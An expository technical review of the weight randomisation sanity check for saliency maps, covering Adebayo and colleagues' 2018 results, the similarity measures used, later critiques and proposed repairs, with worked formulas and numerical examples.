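Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and randomised each layer in turn until no learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. The cascading version shows how the map changes as the network gradually loses everything it has learned. Because the effects of randomisation accumulate across layers, only the independent version shows how much the map depends on a particular layer.

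They used three networks. ImageNet consists of photographs in 1,000 classes, MNIST of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST of small pictures of clothing.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy | Unit of randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, a deep convolutional network | ImageNet | 93.9%, counting a prediction as correct if the right class is among the top five | 17 blocks |
| Small network with two convolutional layers | MNIST, Fashion MNIST | 99.2% on MNIST | Single layers |
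| Multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions | MNIST, Fashion MNIST | 98.7% on MNIST | Single layers |

The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0. In the small convolutional network, the standard deviation was 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results. In Inception v3, the randomisation also reset the biases and the variables that normalise each layer's activations, because training sets these too.

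In an earlier, shorter workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) averaged their similarity scores over 200 images per dataset. They also recorded Inception v3's accuracy after each step, starting from 97% on 1,000 images, so readers could compare the map with the network's remaining accuracy.

The test is still in use. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, offers the cascading version, either top-down or bottom-up, and the independent version. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied all three to a new attribution method, shuffling each layer's weights instead of drawing new ones. In both cascading versions, the maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomised.

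### Four ways to compare two maps

"Similar" needs a definition, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels' scores and ignore their exact sizes. For n pixels without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. One version keeps the signs of the scores and the other takes absolute values first. The maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (4, 3, −2, −1) differ only in two signs. Without signs they are identical, so the correlation is 1. With signs, the ranks are (4, 1, 3, 2) and (4, 3, 1, 2), the squared differences add up to 8, and the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Many saliency maps show absolute values, and a viewer of such a map sees only the unsigned comparison.

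The third measure, SSIM, compares the maps patch by patch. For one patch location, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2\,m_A m_B}{c_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\,v_{AB}}{c_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the scores in each map's patch, v_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. The first factor compares the mean scores of the two patches, and the second is high when the scores rise and fall in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues used patches five pixels wide.

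The fourth measure compares histograms of gradients, where "gradient" means the change of brightness across the picture, not the network's derivatives. The program divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within every cell, and correlates the two maps' records, so maps with the same outlines score high. Adebayo and colleagues computed this measure and SSIM only for ImageNet, because both measures suit natural images better than the artificial structure of MNIST pictures.

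To interpret low scores, Adebayo and colleagues compared 50 real maps with pure noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero. A score near 0 therefore means that two maps have nothing in common by that measure, and a score of 1 means that they agree completely. But they set no threshold between 0 and 1, so deciding whether a method passes takes judgement when its scores are intermediate or disagree.

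### The verdicts of 2018

| Method | Result of the cascading test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | The map barely changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map barely changes | Fail |
| Gradient times input | The outline stays, but the signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | The outline stays, but the signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Mixed |

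The main example is a photograph of a junco, a small bird. In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the independent version, the outline also survived in both methods' maps, whichever layer was random.

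These verdicts depend heavily on the measure. On Inception v3, the signed correlations of the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients followed the same curve, so all three methods pass by that measure alone. Grad-CAM would fail if judged only by SSIM, because its scores stayed near the top of the chart with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This is probably because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, which leaves most five-pixel patches nearly flat. When both patches are flat, their variances and covariance are close to zero, so the second factor in the SSIM formula is close to c₂/c₂ = 1 whatever the maps show.

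The workshop paper had reached a different conclusion about the gradient. It reported that rank correlation for the gradient and integrated gradients fell at first, then showed "remarkable consistency" as randomisation spread through the middle blocks. That comparison used only absolute values. After a published reply criticised this choice, Adebayo and colleagues added the signed correlation to the full paper.

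Adebayo and colleagues have also corrected their result for guided backpropagation. The original paper described the map as completely unaffected by randomisation. In an erratum published with their code, they write that randomising the higher layers leaves the map unaffected but randomising the lower layers distorts it, although the map from a fully random network still looks very much like the input. The correction limits their claim that the map stays almost the same whichever single layer is random. It also makes one of the paper's most striking examples harder to interpret. In that example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's age from X-rays of their bones, and guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a completely random one.

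The result for Guided Grad-CAM is puzzling for another reason. The method multiplies the Grad-CAM map, which changed, by the guided backpropagation map, which barely did, so the product should change too. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submitted draft noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures. In one case, a corner to which Grad-CAM gave no weight was still visible in the product, which could not happen if the maps had been multiplied correctly. The published paper kept the draft's conclusion about Guided Grad-CAM.

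The table lists the conclusions Adebayo and colleagues reached in 2018. Later work has disputed several of them, especially the one on integrated gradients.

### Why the outline survives in some maps

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by something that does not depend on the network. This is easiest to see in a linear model f(x) = w · x. The gradient is w at every point of the path from the baseline x′ to the input, so

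$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-x')\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-x')\odot w.$$

Adebayo and colleagues write wα instead of w under the integral, which introduces an extra factor of one half. For the loan applicant, with the average applicant as baseline, the correct formula gives (2, 3, 0), which adds up to the applicant's lead of 5, as additive completeness requires. The printed formula gives (1, 1.5, 0), which adds up to only 2.5. The error also appears in their conference version, but it does not affect their argument, since halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the rescaled picture. If w is random, the gradient map is pure noise, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a noisy copy of the input.

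The effect is strongest when most of the input is black. Take an image with six pixels, four of which are zero, and suppose that randomising the weights changes the gradient completely:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 3 | −1 | 5 | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient, random weights | −2 | 5 | −3 | 1 | −4 | 6 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
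| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6 score zero whatever the weights are, because their input values are zero. The absolute values of the two gradients have a rank correlation of only 0.03, but those of the two products have a rank correlation of 1. Both products show the same bright shape on the same dark background, although the gradients are unrelated.

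In the table, however, both nonzero scores have changed sign, and the signed correlation of the products is −1. If random weights make each of these scores positive or negative with equal probability, without changing its size, the four possible sign combinations give correlations of 1, 0.2, −0.2 and −1, which average 0. The same multiplication therefore explains both why the outline remains and why the signed correlation disappears.

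For a large image, one can work out how much the shared zeros contribute. If a fraction k of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is approximately

$$\rho\approx\frac{3k}{3k+(1-k)^2}.$$

With half the pixels zero, this gives 0.86, and with 80% zero it gives 0.98. The second case is close to MNIST, where nearly 80% of a typical image is black, as Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out in *A Note about*. Their reply led to the signed comparison in the full paper. Using integrated gradients on 50 MNIST images, they found that the unsigned correlation fell to about 0.4 once they left out the black pixels. It fell no further because both maps still contained the brightness of the remaining pixels as a common factor. Multiplying an MNIST image by each of two unrelated random vectors gave maps with almost the same correlation, 0.42.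 With the signs kept and the black pixels included, the correlation fell to 0.

Photographs contain few truly black pixels, so shared zeros cannot explain the junco example. Adebayo and colleagues therefore multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors, which stood in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, and found that the input still dominated both products. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the input's effect more directly in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, computing integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (x − x′). Removing the factor almost halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, and without it the maps looked like noise from the third randomised layer onwards. The input therefore accounts for much of the SSIM that remains after randomisation, but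 not all of it.

One of the paper's reviewers thought the comparison left out a more basic fault of such methods, which is that they give black pixels a score of zero. This makes some sense on MNIST, where black means there is no pen stroke, but in a photograph a black pixel may be as important as a white or grey one. The reviewer saw this special treatment of black as the main reason to avoid these methods.

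### Why random filters draw edges

Multiplication by the input cannot explain guided backpropagation, which involves no such step. Adebayo and colleagues looked for another source of structure in convolution itself, and analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w. The filter slides over a grey image x, and the network passes each result through a ReLU and adds them all up:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\bigl((w*x)_{ij}\bigr).$$

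Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 if the ReLU has switched it off. Away from the border, each pixel affects nine units, and only the active ones pass on a gradient, so

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends on the image only through which of the nine units around it are on. Where the brightness is uniform, all nine units compute the same number, so they are all on or all off, and the gradient is the same at every pixel. Where the brightness changes sharply, some units may switch off while their neighbours stay on, which makes the gradient differ from that of the surrounding pixels.

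A single row of pixels is enough to check this. Suppose the brightness jumps from 1 to 5 and the filter has three weights, so each unit is a weighted sum of a pixel and its two neighbours.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, filter (2, −3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, filter (−1, 3, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

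(The row continues at the same brightness on both sides.) With the first filter, the unit at pixel 5 computes 2 × 1 − 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 = −3 and switches off, while all the others stay on. With the second, only the unit at pixel 4 switches off. The two filters give different numbers, but both gradients are flat except at the jump. Maps of both would show an edge in the same place, although nobody trained the filters to find edges.

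A filter whose weights are all positive doesn't do this, because every unit stays on and the gradient is constant across the edge. But if a filter has nine weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that they all have the same sign is only 1 in 256.

The argument is much less certain for a deep network than for a single layer. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may "perhaps" apply to stacked layers, and a reviewer called the argument hand-wavy. It also implies that the plain gradient should show edges, yet the plain gradient passed the test on Inception v3. The difference between the gradient and guided backpropagation must therefore come from the altered backward pass, and *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) shows that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input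 image.

Another reviewer questioned whether the edges are an error at all. A network with one convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector followed by a sum, so a correct explanation of it should highlight edges. The same problem affects the paper's comparison with an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced the maps most similar to the detector's output, and their maps also changed least under randomisation. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a picture except its edges and computed the maps again, both methods gave maps that looked much like the originals. But trained networks use edges too, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove that a map is independent of the network. The randomisation result is stronger evidence.

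An untrained network can also process images usefully. The workshop paper cites an experiment in which a classifier that received its features from a random convolutional network misclassified only 2% of MNIST digits. The network slides small filters over the whole image, which preserves much of the image's structure even before training. Some similarity between maps from trained and random networks may therefore reflect a real similarity between the networks.

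### What a verdict allows

A failure shows only that the method is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the randomised weights. These tasks include debugging a trained network. They also include explaining why a network chose one class over another if the map does not depend on the higher layers, where the network turns visual patterns into class scores. The map may still reflect the lower layers or the network's design, and Adebayo and colleagues allow its use where knowledge of the design is enough. A failure also does not directly show that the method is insensitive to the relationship between images and labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues test for that separately by retraining the network on shuffled labels.

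A pass shows only that the map changed, not that either the old or the new map was correct. Binder and colleagues found that maps of pure noise easily get excellent scores.

Methods that pass can also be of little help in finding faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried attribution methods on several kinds of defective model. They first repeated the cascading test on another image network, VGG-16, and confirmed that guided backpropagation and several related methods ignore the higher layers. They then trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs with 10% of the training pictures mislabelled. For each mislabelled picture, they compared the network's map with one from a network trained on the same picture with the correct label. The SSIM between the two maps was at least 0.73 for every method, including the plain gradient, so the maps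 were unlikely to reveal which pictures were mislabelled.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw each model's predictions together with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They firmly rejected the classifier when its top layer was random, but because the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the maps. Such predictions are fairly easy to check by eye, and the study does not show whether people would rely more on the maps in a field they know nothing about.

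## Wrong verdicts from weight randomisation, and repaired tests

The weight randomisation test can fail a method whose scores depend on the model, and it can rate pure noise highest. Critics have traced such errors to four causes: dropping the signs of the scores, using pictures of a single object, mistaking noise for sensitivity, and randomising from the top of the network. None of these critics disputes the premise that an explanation must depend on the model it explains. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call that premise "important and insightful". Binder and colleagues accept the similarity score as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the map at all, but they object to using it to rank methods, which treats the map that changes most as the best explanation.

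### Dropping the signs

In the workshop version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues compared only the absolute values of attributions. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation for integrated gradients on MNIST fell from near 1 to 0, so the method passed the test instead of failing it.

They made the same point with pictures that showed positive and negative scores separately. In the map of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative as more layers were randomised. The trained network's maps highlighted entire strokes, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed.

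Rescaling a map for display also hides a change in the total of its scores. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the integrated gradients scores approaches 0 as the network becomes random, but the rescaled map looks as strong as the trained network's map.

The best reply is that people use the picture, not the numbers. Adebayo and colleagues argue that properties such as the sum of the scores do not affect how viewers perceive a heatmap, because a heatmap cannot usually show them. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at the pictures, and they call for more work on how viewers interpret the difference between the trained and the random map. They also say they have not shown any method to be trustworthy, and their experiments cover one method on one dataset. Integrated gradients therefore passes the test when its signed scores are compared directly, but the unsigned heatmap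 that many people look at may still fail.

Keeping the signs also makes the test lenient, since even the input image with a random sign on each pixel would pass. The signs are not always meaningful, either. Hedström and colleagues take absolute values for SmoothGrad, whose signs they do not regard as a guide to importance, and keep only the positive scores for Grad-CAM. A tester has to choose how to treat signs for each method before running the test, since the choice can determine the verdict.

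### Pictures of a single object

An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike even if the attribution method works correctly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and centred.

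They express the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its four variables are the task T, the image X, the model M (trained or random) and the saliency map S.

$$T\rightarrow M\rightarrow S,\qquad T\rightarrow X\rightarrow S$$

The task determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the tester uses. M and S are therefore connected in two ways, directly and along the path M ← T → X → S, which statisticians call a back-door path. To isolate the effect of the model, Yona and Greenfeld average over the tasks that could have produced the image:

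$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where M_t is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random one. The original test uses only the natural task for each dataset.

Their term for the problem, "confounding", is a little loose, because the original test already compares both models on the same image, and holding X fixed also blocks the back-door path. The useful part of the formula is the range of trained models it covers. The same digit can be an input to networks that have learned quite different tasks, and a map that looks insensitive for one network may not look insensitive for another.

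Yona and Greenfeld built several such tasks.

| Pictures | What the trained network decides | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, about half of them with the lower half deleted | Whether the digit is complete | Clearly differs from the random network's map |
| MNIST digits with an added rectangle, an added circle or nothing | One network identifies the added shape, another the digit | Highlights the shape for one network and the digit for the other |
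| Pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of the photograph from a chosen group of five classes, here the espresso | Highlights only the espresso |

The networks for the added shapes reached 99% accuracy. The one for the photographs, a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the pairs, reached about 77%. Before fine-tuning, its map covered both photographs, as did a random network's map. The plain gradient also passed these tests, so they give no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

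The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores. A defender of the original test can also point out that Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the early layers of trained and untrained networks would differ, then compared the trained network with one that was random throughout. Guided backpropagation does react to the lower layers, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in their erratum. The new tasks do not show that it reacts to the higher layers, where the cascading test found it insensitive.

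Averaging over tasks also makes the test very easy to pass, because a change on one task is normally enough to make Λ(x) differ from zero. Yona and Greenfeld accept this and conclude that a careful version of the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They suggest comparing methods on the user's particular task.

### Noise that looks like sensitivity

A low similarity score can mean that a map responded to the new weights, or that it was noisy to begin with. SSIM shows this clearly. When two patches have the same mean, the first factor of the formula in the previous section equals 1 and only the second remains:

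$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_2+2v_{AB}}{c_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

If both patches have a variance of 0.01 and c₂ is 0.0009, a common setting for scores between 0 and 1, the denominator is 0.0209 and the score depends only on the covariance.

| Correlation between the patches | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| 0 (independent noise) | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.045 | −0.00045 | 0 |

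Two patches of independent noise score 0.04, nearly the best possible result, although neither has anything to do with a model.

Binder and colleagues prove this in general for patches whose covariance is zero or positive. The first factor does not contain the covariance and the second increases with it, so the score is lowest when the covariance is zero. The first factor is also never larger than 1, because 2m_Am_B cannot exceed m_A² + m_B². The lowest score is therefore at most

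$$\frac{c_2}{c_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

Independent noise already gives a score close to zero, but a negative covariance can lower it further, as the last row of the table shows.

Noise can even hide a complete failure. A method that ignores the weights returns the same patch for the trained and the random network, so its SSIM is 1. If the patch has variance 0.01, adding independent noise of the same variance to each copy doubles both variances but leaves the covariance at 0.01, so the score falls to 0.0209/0.0409, or 0.51. With noise of variance 0.09, it falls to 0.10. The method would appear far more sensitive to the model, though only the noise has changed.

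Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose ranks do not vary in opposite directions, the Spearman correlation is also lowest when the ranks have zero covariance. The mean squared difference between two rescaled maps, which is larger when the maps differ more, is 2 for independent maps with mean 0. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. They regard this as suspicious because the gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to fluctuate from one input to the next much like random noise, an effect called gradient shattering.

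The way the tester rescales the maps matters too. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, which depends on a single pixel. Suppose each map contains one pixel ten times as strong as the next. Dividing by it shrinks all the other scores tenfold and their variances a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Two patches of independent noise then have an SSIM of 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82, where they scored 0.04 before. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the square root of the average squared score instead:

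$$\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

This uses every pixel and leaves a score of zero at zero, which for most methods means "no contribution".

A shattered gradient still depends on the model's weights, and computing it twice for the same network and input gives the same map. Noise lowers similarity, so it cannot explain why guided backpropagation failed, since that method's similarity was high. The theorem does show that a method with an SSIM of 0.1 is not necessarily more faithful than one with an SSIM of 0.3.

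### What survives when the top layers are random

Even a perfect method should not give completely new maps in the cascading test. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomised layers above them. If φ does not respond to some pixel, perhaps one in the smooth surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever g is. A method with the dummy property gives that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation. Both maps are therefore dark there, and this part of their similarity is correct.

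Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest five times. In the LRP maps, faces, hats and the outline of a fish still stood out, while the lake, the grass and bare skin remained unimportant. They found a similar pattern when they explained the activations at layer 12 directly, without involving the random layers.

Regions with strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit receives one group of large inputs and one group of small ones, and every large input is at least K times as strong as every small one. Give the unit random weights from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

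$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right),$$

where n_L and n_S are the numbers of large and small inputs. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is 3%. With nine times as many small inputs as large ones, it is 9%. The theorem covers a single unit. For whole networks, Binder and colleagues rely on example maps and on activation statistics from three trained networks, which also gave low probabilities.

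Skip connections, which ResNets use throughout, preserve even more. They copy activations past a layer and add them to its output. Suppose the copied part contributes 3x₁ + x₂ to the class score and the layer itself contributes 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. At the input (1, 1), the two features contribute 3.5 and 0.5. If random weights change the layer's part to −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, the contributions become 2.8 and 1.4. Feature x₁ still matters more because most of the function is unchanged, and a method that returned an unrelated map would be wrong.

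Binder and colleagues found the same thing in ResNet-34 when they randomised one convolutional layer near the top. The 1,000 class scores before and after randomisation were strongly correlated. The LRP map for the correct class also barely changed, and the part that changed had passed through the random layer.

A defender of the test can reply that this last experiment randomised only one layer. In the cascading test, Hedström and colleagues measured an ImageNet accuracy of about 0.001 after the first step, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Someone who wants to know why a network chose one breed of dog over another can expect the map to change after that. But the map need not change everywhere, so a similarity well above zero is not in itself a fault.

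Binder and colleagues suggest refining the test by comparing only the pixels to which the lower layers respond, or by leaving the contribution of the skip connections out of the comparison. They admit that these ideas are hard to define precisely or need a separate design for each architecture, whereas the original test works on any network.

### The opposite ranking under occlusion

Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test contradicted each other. They used three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. In an occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one by one, and recorded how far the prediction fell.

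| Methods | Occlusion | Weight randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, several versions of LRP | Better: the prediction falls further | Worse: the maps change less |
| Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients | Worse | Better |

The four faults above explain part of the contradiction. Noise improves a method's randomisation score but does not help it find the regions that matter to the trained network. A method that correctly identifies what the lower layers ignore scores worse under randomisation, though it should score better under occlusion.

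Binder and colleagues also call the occlusion ranking imperfect, because a partly blurred image is itself implausible and altering the image another way would give different numbers. Blurring may also favour guided backpropagation. It removes fine detail, and guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges whatever the network has learned, so its maps may highlight the places where blurring most harms almost any classifier. Even so, the occlusion test is run on the network someone intends to use. Binder and colleagues say it is unclear which practical property of that network the randomisation test measures, since nobody deploys a network with random top layers.

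### Three repairs

Hedström and colleagues examined three changes to the test. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and, for part of the work, the small network LeNet on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

Their "smooth" version deals with noise by averaging each method's maps over N noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. The tester does this for the trained network and the randomised one, then compares the two averages. They recommend N = 50 because the results changed little beyond that. Averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad considerably, which means these methods did worse. It hardly affected guided backpropagation or a version of LRP that uses only positive contributions.

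With averaging, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either averaging leaves a good deal of noise behind, or noise accounts for only a small part of the difference between the methods. Averaging also turns the gradient method into SmoothGrad, so the test no longer evaluates the original method. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a score for the smooth map may be of little use to someone who sees the noisy one.

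Binder and colleagues had suggested randomising from the bottom up, so that the layers not yet randomised receive meaningless activations from the random layers below. Hedström and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed equally fast in either order, but the maps changed faster when randomisation started at the bottom. Every method did better, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, now responded to them. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, however.

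Randomising from the bottom is also an easier test to pass. It disturbs the whole network at once, so a method that ignores only the top layers can pass it. The top-down version could detect that fault, which a user needs to know about when asking why one class scored higher than another.

The "efficient" version drops the comparison of two maps altogether. The tester sorts the scores of one map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

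$$\xi=-\sum_{i=1}^{100}p_i\log p_i,$$

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. A map with 90% of its scores in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33, and a map with its scores spread equally over four bins has 1.39. The tester then randomises all the weights, computes the entropy ξ̂ of the new map and reports the relative rise:

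$$q=\frac{\hat\xi-\xi}{\xi}.$$

If the entropy rises from 3.0 to 3.6, q is 0.6/3.0 = 0.2. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should be less orderly too. The test needs only two maps per image and doesn't depend on SSIM or the order of the layers.

It also handles noise better. Uniform noise fills all the bins about equally from the start, so its entropy can hardly rise. Random maps ranked lower than in the original test, though in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly lower still.

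But the histogram does not record which pixel has each score. If randomisation moved the same scores to different pixels, the heatmap could look entirely different while q stayed at 0. A rise in entropy is therefore a sign that the map depends on the weights, but the absence of a rise is not good evidence that the map is independent of them.

With this score, no method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. No method's entropy reached the level of fully random scores. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods do poorly in absolute terms but pass the yes-or-no test, since every map changed to some degree.

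That last result is a problem for the critics' position, because if any change counts as a pass, the test rejects none of these methods, including guided backpropagation. To reject one, a tester has to decide how much change is enough, and the critics have shown that the amount depends on noise, architecture and the similarity measure.

Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test's results should stay stable under slight disturbances of the input or the model, and change under severe ones. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of attribution methods.

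| Test | Average reliability | Combinations in which it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0 of 16 |
| Smooth | 0.62 | 7 of 16 |
| Efficient | 0.65 | 9 of 16 |

The improvement is consistent but small, and many individual differences are no larger than their standard deviations. Hedström and colleagues advise against judging a method by any of these scores alone.

### Choosing a measure in 2026

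*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of the weight randomisation test and compares maps by rank correlation and the histogram-of-gradients measure. This avoids the constants in the SSIM formula, but noise lowers rank correlations too.

The paper adds a measure that does not use the maps. It describes the backward calculation behind an attribution as a set of paths from the output to the input, each with a probability. The distance between a trained and a randomised network is then

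$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}},$$

where P(ζ) and Q(ζ) are the probabilities of path ζ in the two networks. H is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common. In the cascading test, it jumped as soon as the first layer was random and stayed near the level for completely random networks.

The maps changed much less. On a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, the maps from one form of LRP still had an unsigned rank correlation of 0.454 after full randomisation. For individual images, the similarity of the maps was almost unrelated to H. The calculation had changed, but much of the change disappeared when the method reduced the calculation to one number per pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* still counts this as a failure of the map, which is reasonable because a user sees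 only the map.

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small classifier for medical images that produces its own attribution over 196 patches. The paper uses several measures to compare this attribution with other methods before and after full randomisation. One is cosine similarity, which treats each map as a vector and measures the angle between the two. Another is the share of patches in one map's top tenth that are also in the other's, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated maps.

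| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in attribution | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE, which masks random parts of the image | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in attribution hardly changed as measured by cosine similarity, but its most important patches before and after randomisation overlapped barely more than they would by chance. Both results can hold because cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, the maps (1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2) rank their four patches in opposite order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.95. Angelakis therefore warns against relying on cosine similarity for smooth maps with no negative scores.

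The ranking of the methods also reverses. Integrated gradients changed most as measured by cosine similarity, and Angelakis describes it as the most clearly sensitive method under every measure. But its overlap of 0.225 is the second highest of the six methods and about twice that of the built-in attribution. With only 28 images per method, differences of this size may not appear again in a larger test.

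## Tracing relevance back through the layers

The weight randomisation test compares finished maps, so it can show that a map ignores the upper layers but not where in the calculation their influence disappears. Many attribution methods pass relevance back from the output to the input one layer at a time. To find where the influence disappears in these methods, a tester can keep the trained weights, change the relevance that enters the backward pass, and follow the change down through the network.

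### Explaining a different class

The simplest change is to explain the same image for another class. The tester compares the map for the correct class with the map for a class picked at random. The two class scores use different weights in the last layer, so a method that returns the same map for both cannot explain why the network scored one class higher than the other. This check needs no access to the network's internals and works on both LIME and LRP.

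Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, used a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the total difference between them was 0.000371. They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class over 200 images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for one group of methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

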